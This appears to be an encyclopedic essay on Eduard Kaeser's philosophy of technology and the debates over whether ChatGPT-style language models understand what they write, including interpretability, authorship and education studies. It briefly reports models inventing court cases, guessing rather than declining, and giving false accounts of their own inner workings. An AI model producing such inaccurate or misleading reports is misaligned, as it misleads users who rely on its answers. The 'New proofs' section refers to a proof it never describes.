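# Eduard Kaeser on ChatGPT and large language models

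## Who Eduard Kaeser is and what he wrote about machines before and after ChatGPT

Eduard Kaeser (born in Bern in 1948) is a Swiss physicist, philosopher and essayist who writes about how machines affect the people who live with them. Until 2012 he taught physics and mathematics at a Gymnasium, a Swiss school that prepares pupils for university, and he also wrote for newspapers and magazines. He had been publishing on the subject of machines for nearly two decades when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The chatbot made large language models a subject of public debate. These programs are trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables them to write text.

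The description of Kaeser's ideas here is based on a long article from 2004, and that of his career on a CV that ends in 2018. None of his essays from 2023 or later were used, so this account does not include a dated list of his writings on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content on request) or attribute any opinion of ChatGPT to him. He may well have published essays on these subjects, since he had a blog and two online magazines to publish in.

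### Career and outlets

*CV Eduard Kaeser* says that Kaeser first studied theoretical physics at the University of Bern, then the history of science and philosophy. He took his doctorate in philosophy, though at the science faculty, with the thesis "Fortschritt und Verdrängung" (Progress and Displacement). He then lectured temporarily at the university and worked for a coordination office for general ecology. He also wrote a Habilitation, the second thesis that German-speaking universities traditionally expect of future professors, titled "Der Fremde, das Tier, der Automat" (The Stranger, the Animal, the Automaton). He never submitted it because his supervising professor died, but part of it went into his 2015 book *Artfremde Subjekte*.

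His newspaper work appeared in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung (NZZ), the weeklies Die Zeit and WOZ, the Aargauer Zeitung and Bern's Der Bund. He also wrote online for Journal21 and diesseits.ch, and on his blog, "Philosofaxen". By 2018 he described his main interest as anthropology in the age of the artificial, and gave his NZZ column series "Conditio techno-humana" as an example. Anthropology here means the philosophical question of what a human being is. His CV lists eight books between 2007 and 2018. The first is *Der Körper im Zeitalter seiner Entbehrlichkeit* (The Body in the Age of Its Dispensability) and the last is *Der Mensch im Technozän* (The Human Being in the Technocene).

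### "Autonomous artefacts": the argument of 2004

In the subtitle of *Autonome Artefakte*, an article in the sociology journal *Soziale Welt*, Kaeser (2004) asks whether autonomous artefacts are a test case for human autonomy. He starts with people's habit of handing over physical and mental work to machines and then talking loosely of automata that "decide", "plan", "perceive" or "foresee". In his account, people come to treat the machines as partners or even enemies, and to live with them much as they live with other people and with animals.

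Kaeser asks what this language does to the people who use it. If engineers manage to reproduce in artificial systems whatever makes us human, he asks, what was so special about being human? This reverses the burden of proof, since people now have to show that they are better than the device. Kaeser credits the diagnosis to the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote in the 1950s of a "Promethean shame" in which people begin to see themselves as defective versions of their machines. Kaeser grants that devices outdo us in many respects, but he objects to the "vulgar determinism" of writers who treat the takeover as unstoppable and want to turn the study of human beings into a branch of technology.

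Kaeser argues that people and devices combine the way waves do in physics. When two independent wave trains overlap, they form a new pattern that can look quite unlike either of them, which physicists call interference. In his view, writing with a fountain pen and editing text on a computer are two different interferences, and each makes the person a different kind of writer. He takes the word "interference" from the French sociologist Bruno Latour but does not adopt Latour's wider theory, which puts humans and things on an equal footing.

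In the older picture, which Kaeser calls "classical", a sovereign user picks up a hammer, drives in a nail and puts the hammer down again, and is responsible for using it sensibly. Kaeser thinks most discussion of responsible technology still assumes this picture, although the technology has changed. He used to calculate with the help of a slide rule, whereas he now operates a modern calculator so that it calculates. This example is weak, since a long manual is little evidence of autonomy, but it leads to a better one, the off switch. Sceptics of technology are often told that they are free to turn a device off. Kaeser answers that they can, but that they can't so quickly turn off the pattern of behaviour it has produced, just as people who put a clock in a drawer still live by the hour.

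Kaeser also argues, following the American theorist of technology Langdon Winner, that buyers choose most freely when an invention is new. Once most people own it, they organize work, travel and communication around it, and those who would rather do without it cannot. He writes that innovations resemble laws in this respect, which can fix the framework of public life for generations.

Kaeser discusses the machine as partner through two cases. The first comes from his own classroom: pupils who handed in work late blamed a crashed computer, and felt unjustly treated when he blamed them. He came to think that they wanted him to judge pupil and computer as a unit and divide the guilt between them. The second is a failure in air traffic control. If it wasn't a simple human error, it is hard to say whether the software developers, the heads of the computing centres, the airline executives or the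 politicians who approved the system should answer for it, and perhaps no one in particular should.

To grant a device "subjectivity", in Kaeser's sense, is to describe how people behave towards it. Someone playing against a chess computer naturally feels that they face an opponent rather than a heap of circuits, just as nobody plays against another person's neurons. It does not follow that anyone could build a "machine self" into the device, which he calls an unfulfillable dream of roboticists. He also does not accept the computer as a moral or legal subject. He calls the general mood "techno-animism" and traces it back to the automatic temple doors of Hero of Alexandria.

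Kaeser dismisses the machine self in a parenthesis, without giving an argument. The article is much stronger on what happens to users than on what machines can never do, and it does not prove that no program could think or mean anything.

The body carries most of the remaining argument. Kaeser draws on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who described a woman keeping the feather in her hat clear of obstacles without any calculation, because she feels where it is, as we feel where our hand is. Skilled users absorb their tools in this way. German phenomenologists call it *Einleibung*, taking a thing into one's lived body. But the traffic runs in both directions, and from that Kaeser derives a series of double effects that he regards as built into every device rather than as side effects:

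- Whoever uses a device also adapts to it. The pen requires fine movements of the hand, while the keyboard requires only that the fingers press keys.
- A device that extends an ability can end by replacing it. The hammer extends the fist, and a machine can then swing the hammer without one.
- A device strengthens by narrowing. The microscope sharpens sight within a thin plane and loses the depth around it.

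His longest example is aviation. The aeroplane began as an extension of human powers, then engines replaced muscles, and the pilot withdrew to the cockpit and finally became an operator of equipment. But the French sociologist Victor Scardigli, whose field study Kaeser uses, also found that pilots fell back on manual skill and flying experience to counterbalance the automated systems. Shoshana Zuboff had found something similar in computerised factories and offices, where workers' experience could gain new importance. Kaeser concludes that replacing an ability can also free that ability from necessity. Europeans once had to walk, but trains and cars removed the need, so a city dweller can now walk by choice.

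These cases show that old skills can regain value after automation, not that they generally do. For flying, Kaeser himself leaves open whether automation and the pilot's skill will ever reinforce each other, and he reports that Scardigli did not expect them to, given the airlines' commercial pressures.

Kaeser's practical conclusion is that people should ask whether they want what they can do, whereas engineers used to ask whether we can do what we want. Offered a robot duplicate in place of a real person, or a virtual city in place of Bern or Berlin, he replies, "Fine, but do I even want to be able to do that?" He insists that this question is not a reflex against technology. It requires only that people keep some idea of what it is like not to use the device. He ends by linking this to the philosopher Helmuth Plessner, who held that human beings are artificial by nature and have always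 needed tools and culture to complete them. Kaeser agrees, and adds that however far technology carries people outside themselves, they remain creatures with bodies.

### Writings from 2009 to 2018

"Ecce robot" followed in 2010 in *Kommunikation*, an issue of the Deutsches Museum's magazine *Kultur & Technik* about communication. Its subtitle is the question of whether robots are the better humans. In the editorial, Sabrina Landes introduced Kaeser as one of two contributors asking how individuals and society could help shape the communications revolution responsibly.

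In his CV, Kaeser lists such pieces under technology, "including Artificial Intelligence and all that", except for a few on the brain, which are under science. He returned to the subject steadily, mostly in the daily press, as the selection below shows.

| Date | Title | Outlet |
|---|---|---|
| February 2009 | Google oder Was Technik aus Menschen macht (Google, or What Technology Makes of People) | Merkur |
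| 20 August 2011 | Der Mensch als Maschine (The Human Being as Machine) | NZZ |
| 19 February 2014 | Den Stecker ziehen (Pulling the Plug) | NZZ |
| 22 May 2014 | Den Roboter feuern? (Fire the Robot?) | WOZ |
| 11 April 2015 | Eine App für das Gewissen (An App for the Conscience) | Aargauer Zeitung |
| 2015/16 | Der gute Roboter (The Good Robot) | Scheidewege |
| 13 March 2016 | Das Gehirn rechnet nicht (The Brain Does Not Compute) | NZZ |
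| 22 June 2017 | Auf der Schwelle zum "Maschinozän" (On the Threshold of the "Machinocene") | NZZ |
| 23 November 2017 | Beherrschen uns Algorithmen wirklich? (Do Algorithms Really Rule Us?) | NZZ |

### How a language model produces text

In 2004, Kaeser had calculators, chess computers and autopilots in mind. A chatbot differs from these machines because it produces ordinary language, which people use to deal with one another. *KI genauso anders wie wir* (2025) describes a loop in which the program calculates one sign that could follow the user's input, adds it to the input, and takes the longer text as its next input, until it pauses and waits for the user. The input also includes everything earlier in the conversation. In practice, the "sign" is a token, which may be a whole word or part of one.

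Given the unfinished sentence "Her computer crashed, so she handed in the essay", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In this example, with invented figures, "late" gets 0.62, "on" 0.17, "by" 0.09, and all other tokens together 0.12. The program usually draws a token at random according to these weights, so "late" comes next in about 62 runs out of 100. If it draws "on", the model calculates new probabilities for the longer sentence, and "paper" might now get 0.55. The probability of "on paper" is then 0.17 × 0.55, or about 9 per cent. If the sentence didn't mention the crash, the probabilities of both "late" and "paper" would probably be lower.

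The probabilities come from training. The model's internal numbers, its parameters, are random at first, so its predictions are useless. The developers run the model over a very large body of existing text, and at each position the training program compares the prediction with the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, which is about 0.48 if the probability was 0.62 but 3.9 if it was only 0.02. The program then shifts all the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Nobody enters grammar rules or a list of facts. *Der Sprachsgebrauchsautomat*, a paper addressed to scholars and teachers of German, argues that GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT, replaces "meaning" with "probability of occurrence". That correctly describes the penalty, since nothing in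 the formula refers to the things the words are about. The paper also argues that GPT stores phrases and not knowledge, but the formula alone cannot settle this because it is a claim about what the parameters end up containing.

A model trained only in this way continues text, so it may well follow a question with three more questions. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on examples of good answers and on human feedback. People compare several answers to the same request and mark the best one. A second program learns to predict these preferences, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Developers also train many newer models on problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. The finished chatbot still produces one token at a time, but the probabilities now also reflect the raters' preferences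 and which solutions passed the checks.

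## Whether a language model understands what it writes

Much of the dispute about whether language models understand concerns what forms inside them during training, which the training method alone does not settle. Understanding a sentence here means grasping what its words refer to and what follows from them. Some philosophers think this requires a living body, experiences or intentions. Others think any system with the right abilities understands, whatever it is made of.

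### Kaeser's position

Kaeser returned to machine minds in *Künstliche Intelligenz und smarte Maschinen* (2025) (Artificial Intelligence and Smart Machines), a collection that the Basel publisher Schwabe announced for December 2025 and whose subtitle describes it as critical essays on a "new Copernican turn". According to Schwabe's summary, smart machines do work once thought to require human intelligence, which forces us to reconsider what intelligence, consciousness and personality mean. Schwabe adds that humans, who used to claim the central perspective for themselves, now learn about themselves through the artefacts they make. In Schwabe's description, Kaeser exposes both the appeal of ascribing consciousness to machines and the fatalism of leaving final decisions to algorithms.

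The summary gives the book's general position but none of its arguments. It does not mention the "stochastic parrot", so it does not show whether Kaeser adopts, qualifies or rejects that comparison, or whether he thinks people sometimes parrot too. The position fits his 2004 article, where he dismissed the idea of a built-in "machine self". It is unclear whether fluent chatbots have since changed his reasons.

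In his CV, Kaeser also lists an article published in the NZZ on 20 October 2012, "Alan Turing und seine gefährliche Idee" (Alan Turing and His Dangerous Idea). It is unclear from the title which idea he meant. Turing's best-known proposal about machine thinking, from 1950, was to replace the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to work out which is which. If the interrogator can't reliably tell, Turing saw little reason to deny that the machine thinks.

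On Kaeser's 2004 argument, a machine could win this game without settling anything about its inner life. Someone typing to a chatbot will naturally treat it as a conversation partner, much as his chess player faced an opponent, but that behaviour is the person's, not the chatbot's. This is a reasonable warning against inferring a mind too quickly from the impression of one. It also counts against hasty denials, since the user's impression is equally poor evidence that the chatbot has no mind.

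### What the parrot comparison meant

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and colleagues (2021). Most of the paper deals with the energy that ever larger models consume, their undocumented training data, and the prejudices they pick up from it. The phrase appears in a passage on why people misjudge the models' output. When we listen to someone, we form an idea of what they believe and what they want us to grasp, and we interpret their words accordingly. We automatically do the same with a model's text. But according to the paper, the model has no intention to communicate and no picture of the world or its reader. It is "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely they are to combine, and the reader supplies the meaning.

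This is close to Kaeser's 2004 point about what users bring to their devices. Bender and colleagues go further than he did by also making a claim about what the language model lacks. Some parts of that claim could be true and others false, since a program might contain a usable model of the world and still have no intention of communicating anything.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" has become blunter in popular use. It won a special category for artificial intelligence that the American Dialect Society added to its Word of the Year vote for 2023. Ben Zimmer, who chaired the society's new words committee, wrote about the term in the Wall Street Journal in January 2024. The headline material, which Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab* reproduces, traces "stochastic" to an ancient Greek word for guesswork and says the term suggests that the programs "are just mimicking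 whatever they see". The claim that a model only mimics is stronger than the claim that it stitches text together, and it is easier to refute, since a model can produce a sentence that nobody has written before.

Others have applied the label to people. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter in December 2022 that he was a stochastic parrot and so were his readers. People do recite phrases, but when asked, they can often explain them, apply them to new cases or take them back. Altman's joke doesn't settle whether models can do these things too, or whether doing them is enough for understanding.

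### Words without things

A year before the parrot paper, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had set out the underlying argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), with a story about an octopus. Two people live on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and becomes so good at predicting the messages that it can cut one islander off and reply in their place. It manages small talk well. Then a bear attacks the remaining islander, who has some sticks and asks how to use them for defence. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, only the words for them, and in the story it cannot help. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Such a system lacks grounding, the connection between words and the things, perceptions or actions they are about.

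The octopus story has turned out to be a poor prediction of performance. A current chatbot will give sensible advice about bears and sticks, because people have written a great deal about both. Developers also train many models on images and let them operate software and receive the results, which gives their words some connection to things outside language. A defender of the octopus argument can reply that giving correct advice isn't the same as understanding. That may be right, but it changes the argument, because the original story was supposed to show the lack of meaning through a failure that anyone could observe.

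The philosophy of language offers an account of meaning that does not depend on reference. *Der Sprachsgebrauchsautomat* opens with Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark in the *Philosophical Investigations* that the meaning of a word is its use in the language. Wittgenstein was opposing the idea that each sign refers to a fixed object, and the paper presents ChatGPT as a new argument in the long debate over his view. If meaning is use, and a program has learned from trillions of words how people use them, it is hard to say what more it would have to learn to know what they mean.

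But Wittgenstein's "use" was wider than that. He limited the remark to a large class of cases, and his first examples show people doing things together. A builder calls out "Slab!" and an assistant brings one. Someone who had read every transcript from the building site would know when the word tends to occur, but could not yet take part in the work. On this reading, a text-only model has learned a large part of the use of words and missed another part, which is considerable for "slab" and perhaps very small for "therefore".

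A language model can pick up from human texts how people describe their feelings. In response to a questionnaire about strange or unfamiliar experiences, GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, once wrote that it had felt more anxious since the start of the pandemic and had been having intrusive thoughts about the virus. The reply would not look out of place among those of human participants. GPT-3 had not lived through a pandemic, but its training text contained many accounts by anxious people, which are enough to explain the answer. The example is good evidence that a model's reports about itself should carry little weight. It is much weaker evidence about how well the model understands anxiety, since a psychologist who has never had a panic attack can still know what usually follows one.

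The most demanding version of the doubt concerns the body. In *Aus Fleisch und Blut!* (Of Flesh and Blood), a 2026 article in a German philosophy magazine, Reiter objects to the picture of the body as hardware on which the mind runs as software. He argues that two people talking are present to each other as living people, not as brains exchanging signals. He borrows Maurice Merleau-Ponty's word *Zwischenleiblichkeit*, roughly "between-bodiliness", for what they sense of one another before any conscious thought. As everyday evidence, he cites the emptiness after a video conference, tired people's inability to concentrate, and the way a sunset looks romantic to someone in love but like a farewell to someone who has just lost a partner. He quotes the psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs, for whom a human being is above all a creature of flesh and blood that experiences and is aware of itself.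 Reiter concludes that there is no pure thinking, because thought always contains one's own body and those of others.

Kaeser also relied on Merleau-Ponty in 2004. But Reiter's examples show how human thinking depends on human bodies. To conclude that nothing else could think, he would need to show that all thinking depends on them, and the example of tiredness can't show that. His video conference example weakens his case further because it suggests that understanding a person differs from understanding sentences, since people who miss each other's presence on a screen usually still understand what is said. Reiter's argument is persuasive about understanding another person "in the full sense of the word", but understanding a paragraph about tax law may require much less.

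### Combining skills

Sanjeev Arora, a computer scientist at Princeton, has made the best-known quantitative case against the claim that language models are stochastic parrots. He and Anirudh Goyal argued in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) that a passage typically requires several skills at once, such as following an irony, drawing an inference and knowing some physics. A model that predicts text better must fail on fewer passages. If skills are mixed more or less at random across passages, the model also gets better at combinations it has rarely or never seen.

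Yu, Kaur, Gupta, Arora and colleagues turned this into a test in *Skill-Mix* (2023). They drew a few skills at random from a long list, drew a topic, and asked a model to write a few sentences on that topic using all the skills. In one case the topic was duelling, and the skills were metaphor, everyday physics, statistical inference and self-serving bias. GPT-4 wrote as a boastful duellist who compares the fight to a dance, says victory is as certain as a dropped object falling, reasons from how nimble famous duellists usually are, and would blame any defeat on the uneven ground.

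The force of the test lies in the number of combinations. A list of 100 skills contains about 75 million different sets of five. Suppose, with invented figures, that a training collection holds 100 billion passages, that each skill appears in one passage in 100, and that one passage in 10,000 is about duelling. If these things occur independently of each other, the number of passages one can expect to contain a given set of five skills and also to concern duelling is

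100,000,000,000 × (1/100)⁵ × 1/10,000 = 0.001.

Almost none of these combinations would therefore be in the collection, so a model that handles many of them cannot be retrieving examples. GPT-4 did reasonably well with combinations of five skills, which Yu and colleagues took as a sign that it went beyond parroting.

The calculation depends on the assumption that skills occur independently, and skills do cluster. Metaphor and boasting probably appear together more often than by chance, particularly in stories about duels. Language models also did most of the grading. Still, the clustering would have to be extreme for copying to explain the results. The test does not address the part of the 2021 claim about intention, because a program could combine skills in new ways without meaning anything by the result.

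### What would count as understanding

The two sides now disagree less about what models do than about whether that is enough for understanding. For Turing and those who follow him, understanding is an ability. Someone understands a word if they can use it correctly, explain it, draw conclusions from it and notice when others misuse it, and a machine that does all this reliably understands it too. If a model explained a rule perfectly but then broke it in every new case, defenders of this view would have to admit that it had learned only the explanation.

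John Searle gave the classic reply in 1980. He imagined himself in a room, answering Chinese messages by matching symbols according to a rule book. His answers are excellent, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Critics answered that he is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand even if he doesn't. Searle replied that he could memorise the rule book and still not understand. Few people on either side have changed their minds over this exchange.

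If understanding requires experience, a model's writing cannot prove that it understands, because a model trained on human texts can write whatever an experiencing being would write. How well a chatbot writes therefore cannot confirm or refute the view. The view could still be true, and we face a milder form of the same difficulty with animals. Chatbot output also seems unable to settle whether Kaeser is right to reject the machine self. His claims about users, however, can be tested, since anyone can check how people respond to a machine and whether they are right to trust it.

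Trösch (2026) reported in *KI mit Bewusstsein?*, published in July on the Swiss site Watson, that an Anthropic study of the inner workings of its model Claude had revived the debate about machines with feelings. Such studies can matter a great deal to someone who defines consciousness by how a system processes information. For Reiter, who ties the mind to a living body, they would show only that the machine is more intricate.

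### Planned rhymes

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic studied how a model writes verse. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found internal activity linked to "rabbit" and "habit" before the second line had begun, although a model that produces one token at a time might be expected to look for a rhyme only at the last word. When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added activity for "green", it wrote a line that led sensibly to "green" but did not rhyme.

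This is strong evidence because when the researchers changed the supposed plan, the line changed too. Kaeser's chess player may imagine an opponent in the machine, but the evidence for the rhyme word in Claude doesn't depend on the user's imagination. In another experiment, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found an intermediate step that represented Texas, and when they replaced it with the one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If the same holds for other models, this is hard to reconcile with the idea that a language model stores only phrases.

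Some of the study's findings also support the doubters. Claude added 36 and 59 by two parallel routes, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it had done this, it described the carry-the-one method taught in school. Its explanation came from human texts about arithmetic, much as GPT-3's pandemic anxiety came from human texts about the pandemic. The researchers also got a satisfying account of the model's workings for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Planning a rhyme is a modest kind of purpose, and it doesn't change the case for or against Kaeser's "machine self".

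### New proofs

Mathematics is a good place to test whether a language model grasps what follows from what, which is part of understanding. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, regardless of how convincing the proof sounds.

No training text could have contained this proof. Mathematicians had already constructed similar operators on other kinds of spaces, and the model may well have drawn on that work, as a human author would have. It is hard to think of better evidence that a model can grasp what follows from what, which is one part of understanding, and "haphazardly stitching" no longer usefully describes a system that can do this.

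Grounding matters less here than it did with the bear, since nobody has ever touched an infinite-dimensional space. George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez argued, however, in *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000) that human mathematics grows out of bodily experience, such as moving along a path or putting things into containers. If they are right, a model may acquire the results of that experience from the texts it learns from, and it would not need a body of its own to go further.

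Such a proof is consistent with Kaeser's position in 2004, when he granted that devices outdo us in many respects. It makes his question about what was so special about being human more pressing, since anyone who would have answered "mathematical invention" needs another answer. But the proof is valid whether or not the machine experienced anything in finding it, so it is not evidence for or against his claim about a machine self.

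### Guessing

Language models also give wrong answers to some questions instead of declining to answer. One way to measure this is to take all the questions a model either gets wrong or declines, and calculate the share it gets wrong. For example, if a model gets 180 questions wrong and declines 120, the rate is 180 out of 300, or 60 per cent.

A parrot would be expected to invent fluently, so a high rate of invention fits that description of a language model and a low rate does not. If the rate differs widely between models, then producing text token by token does not by itself force a model to guess, and the difference probably comes from how developers train it. The rate also doesn't measure how much a model knows, because it leaves out every question the model answers correctly. A low rate may reflect some internal sign of what the model knows or just a trained habit of declining difficult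 questions, and one can't tell which from the percentages.

A model's guessing is most relevant to what Kaeser wrote about users. A person who admits to not knowing something gives others a reason to believe them the next time, and people easily extend that trust to a machine they treat as a partner. If a model often guesses when it does not know, its confident tone is a poor reason to trust it, whether or not the model has a mind.

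## Authorship, education and public enthusiasm

Kaeser writes directly about ChatGPT in the essay "Den Algorithmen ist die Demokratie scheissegal" (Algorithms Don't Give a Shit About Democracy). It appeared in *Menschliche Erkenntnis in der Ära Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), a booklet from the Forum für Universität und Gesellschaft on a lecture series held in Bern in the winter of 2024/25. The essay is mainly about democracy, and Kaeser only sketches his views on writing, learning and enthusiasm for AI, in a few paragraphs each.

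The title adapts a remark by the American philosopher John Haugeland that computers "don't give a damn". Haugeland meant that people who follow a story or a conversation have something at stake in life and can be embarrassed or relieved by what they hear, while a computer has nothing at stake. Kaeser extends this idea to democracy and then to truth.

### Authorship

Kaeser argues that programs like ChatGPT only simulate writing, because they generate a sequence of words without "knowing" whether it is true or even means anything. He concludes that such tools corrode the "will to truth", which he considers the basic motive of democracy. In support, he cites the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who wrote in 1929 that people cannot sensibly talk of opinions unless they recognise some authority that judges those opinions.

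Kaeser's remark about the German verb *meinen* (to mean, to hold an opinion) comes closest to explaining what a text loses when nobody means it. He has read that the word is related to *Gemeinschaft* (community) and once had little to do with asserting things. He says that anyone who puts forward an opinion signals a wish to contribute to something shared. The etymology is uncertain, but the idea does not depend on it. Kaeser does not apply the idea to chatbots, though it fits them well. A generated paragraph on pension reform may contain excellent arguments, but until a person adopts it, nobody is offering it to anyone, and nobody will defend or retract it.

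This loss is real, but it differs from the loss of truth. A thermometer is indifferent to truth, but people rightly rely on it because its makers tied its readings to the temperature. In *ChatGPT is Bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) take a position close to Kaeser's, using Harry Frankfurt's distinction between liars, who want to hide the truth, and bullshitters, who are indifferent to it. But we can't infer from a program's indifference how often its sentences are false. That depends on how its developers trained it and on what its users check.

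Kaeser also asks, without offering evidence, whether people will pick up this indifference and stop caring whether their own sentences are true. One experiment points the other way. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had Americans who believed a conspiracy theory argue about it with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had instructed to change their minds. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A program indifferent to truth had made people's beliefs more accurate, at least when its operators intended that. Operators with worse aims could presumably use the same persuasiveness to spread falsehoods.

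Courts have been clearer than philosophers about who is responsible for a generated text. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm 5,000 dollars over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked the chatbot whether the cases were real and had accepted its answer that they were. The judge saw nothing improper in using such a tool, but he held that lawyers must check what they file. Kaeser's pupils once wanted him to divide the blame between them and their crashed computers, but the court refused to divide it between the lawyers and ChatGPT.

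If people are responsible for a text they got from a machine, perhaps they are also its authors. The case is strongest when they direct the program closely and rework what it produces. The novelist Rie Kudan, who won Japan's Akutagawa Prize in January 2024, said that about five per cent of her book came word for word from ChatGPT. She later explained that these were passages in which a character consults a chatbot. Kudan still seems to be the book's only author. But someone who types one line and prints the result has done little more than a customer who orders a portrait. The US Copyright Office drew roughly this line in January 2025, in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. It concluded that prompts alone give a person too little control over the result for copyright, but that people can hold copyright in what they themselves add, select or arrange.

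Nothing in Kaeser's essay rules out that a person using a chatbot is still writing, even if the machine only simulates writing. His 2004 idea of interference treats a person with a pen and a person at a keyboard as two different kinds of writer, so a person revising a chatbot's draft could be a third. But he doesn't discuss writing with a chatbot, or who should get the credit for the result.

Hannes Bajohr, a literary scholar and writer at Berkeley who spoke in the same series, considers whether AI can create art a social question, according to the summary by the Forum für Universität und Gesellschaft. In his view, a text becomes literature when publishers, critics and readers recognise it as such, whether or not it is measurably novel. He complains that AI research has reduced creativity to such measures. He holds that a program can generate texts but can't establish itself as an author,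 and that its output acquires meaning when people select and arrange it. His example is *Pharmako-AI*, a book that treats the program's passages as part of a creative unconscious.

Bajohr and Kaeser both deny that the machine is an author, but their reasons would have different consequences if readers began to follow a particular program's novels as they now follow a novelist's. Bajohr would have to concede that the program had gained something of an author's standing, or explain why this recognition doesn't count. Kaeser would still deny that it was an author, because it would still have nothing at stake.

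Kaeser gave a talk on "Originality in the Digital Context" at a cultural heritage congress in Biel in March 2018, according to his CV. The essay touches on originality only where he argues that generative AI tends to generate stereotypes, with the prejudices built in. He reasons that learning systems look for patterns and find them most easily where something recurs often, and that a stereotype is a recurring pattern.

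An experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, partly supports Kaeser. They asked nearly 300 people to write very short stories and let some of them get ideas from GPT-4. Readers who did not know which stories had had help rated the assisted ones as more creative on average, and the least creative writers gained most. But the assisted stories resembled one another more. So each writer may have good reason to accept the help even if readers end up with a narrower range of stories. The argument from repetition is incomplete, though, because a rare combination of common patterns may be original, and people write original books that way too.

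### Education

According to Kaeser, anyone who asks "Why still learn to write, if the machine can do it just as well?" has already fallen for the machine. He hears a dangerous resignation in the question, and it reminds him of Immanuel Kant's 1784 essay on enlightenment. Kant mocked people who find it comfortable to remain immature. They rely on a book for their understanding, a pastor for their conscience and a doctor to judge their diet, so they needn't make any effort themselves.

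Kaeser argues that "intelligent" technology tempts people to make themselves stupid, because they come to believe that they can leave the thinking to it. He does not claim that the technology itself makes them stupid. The new tools extend people's mental abilities but also make it tempting to neglect them. Kaeser described this double effect in 2004 and now applies it to writing. He also draws a political conclusion from it, that a democracy can come under pressure from within when its citizens no longer feel any need to think.

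Kaeser's argument depends on the unstated premise that learning to write is a way of learning to think. This is plausible, since people who try to put an argument on paper often discover a missing step that they might not notice if they were given a finished page. Kaeser taught for decades and lectured on teaching in the age of Web 2.0 at a Gymnasium in Liestal in 2011, but he doesn't say in the essay which kinds of writing pupils should still do unaided, at what age, or for how long.

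The best reply comes from his own former subject, mathematics, where teachers once feared that calculators would ruin arithmetic. Hembree and Dessart (1986) reviewed 79 studies in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons mostly kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills, except in fourth grade, where sustained use seemed to hold average pupils back. Chatbots may turn out the same way, although they can take a whole textbook problem and return a worked solution, while a calculator leaves the pupil to decide what to calculate.

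Kaeser allows for this reply. He writes that automating an ability does not mean giving it up, and he asks whether handing tasks to devices is a zero-sum game in which people necessarily lose what the machine gains. He does not answer the question, but researchers have begun to test this in classrooms.

Bastani, Bastani, Sungu and colleagues (2025) ran a large trial at a Turkish secondary school, which they describe in *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly a thousand pupils took part in four mathematics sessions of 90 minutes each. The teacher first reviewed the material, then the pupils practised, and finally they sat an exam without any aids. The researchers assigned whole classes at random to one of three conditions for the practice phase:

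| Help during practice | Practice score compared with books and notes | Exam score compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot running on GPT-4 | 48 per cent higher | 17 per cent lower |
| GPT-4 set up as a tutor, with teachers' hints and instructions not to give away the answer | 127 per cent higher | no clear difference |

The percentages are relative. If the pupils with books had averaged 60 points in the exam, a result 17 per cent lower would be about 50. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot often just asked for the solution, and afterwards they did not think they had learned less. This is close to what Kaeser fears, including that people do not notice the effect. But the tutor version, which used the same underlying model, largely removed the harm, so how the chatbot helped pupils mattered more than whether they used one. The tutor group's very large lead in practice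 also disappeared in the exam, which should make schools wary of judging such tools by how well pupils do while using them.

The best-known study on writing is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* by Kosmyna, Hauptmann, Yuan and colleagues (2025). In it, 54 adults from Boston-area universities wrote short essays on questions from an American college admission test while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine and the third used no tools. The group without tools showed the strongest coupling between brain regions and the ChatGPT group the weakest. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in the ChatGPT group couldn't correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. The gap narrowed later, perhaps because all the participants then expected to be asked for a quote.

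The researchers also asked participants whether they considered their essays their own. Only about half of the ChatGPT group claimed full ownership, compared with nearly everyone who had worked without tools. This finding concerns authorship as well as learning, because many ChatGPT users would not fully claim texts they had requested and submitted themselves.

The brain recordings are weaker evidence than headlines suggested. Less coupling during a task may only mean that the tool reduced the effort required, as tools are meant to do. The study didn't test whether anyone became a worse writer, and only 18 people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT had to work without it and the others could try it. The Turkish trial measured learning, but only in mathematics, over a few sessions, and with a 2023 chatbot that got about half of the practice problems wrong. Neither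 study followed anyone for years or can show whether people who have already learned to write lose the skill by delegating it. Neither addresses Kaeser's claim about citizens and democracy.

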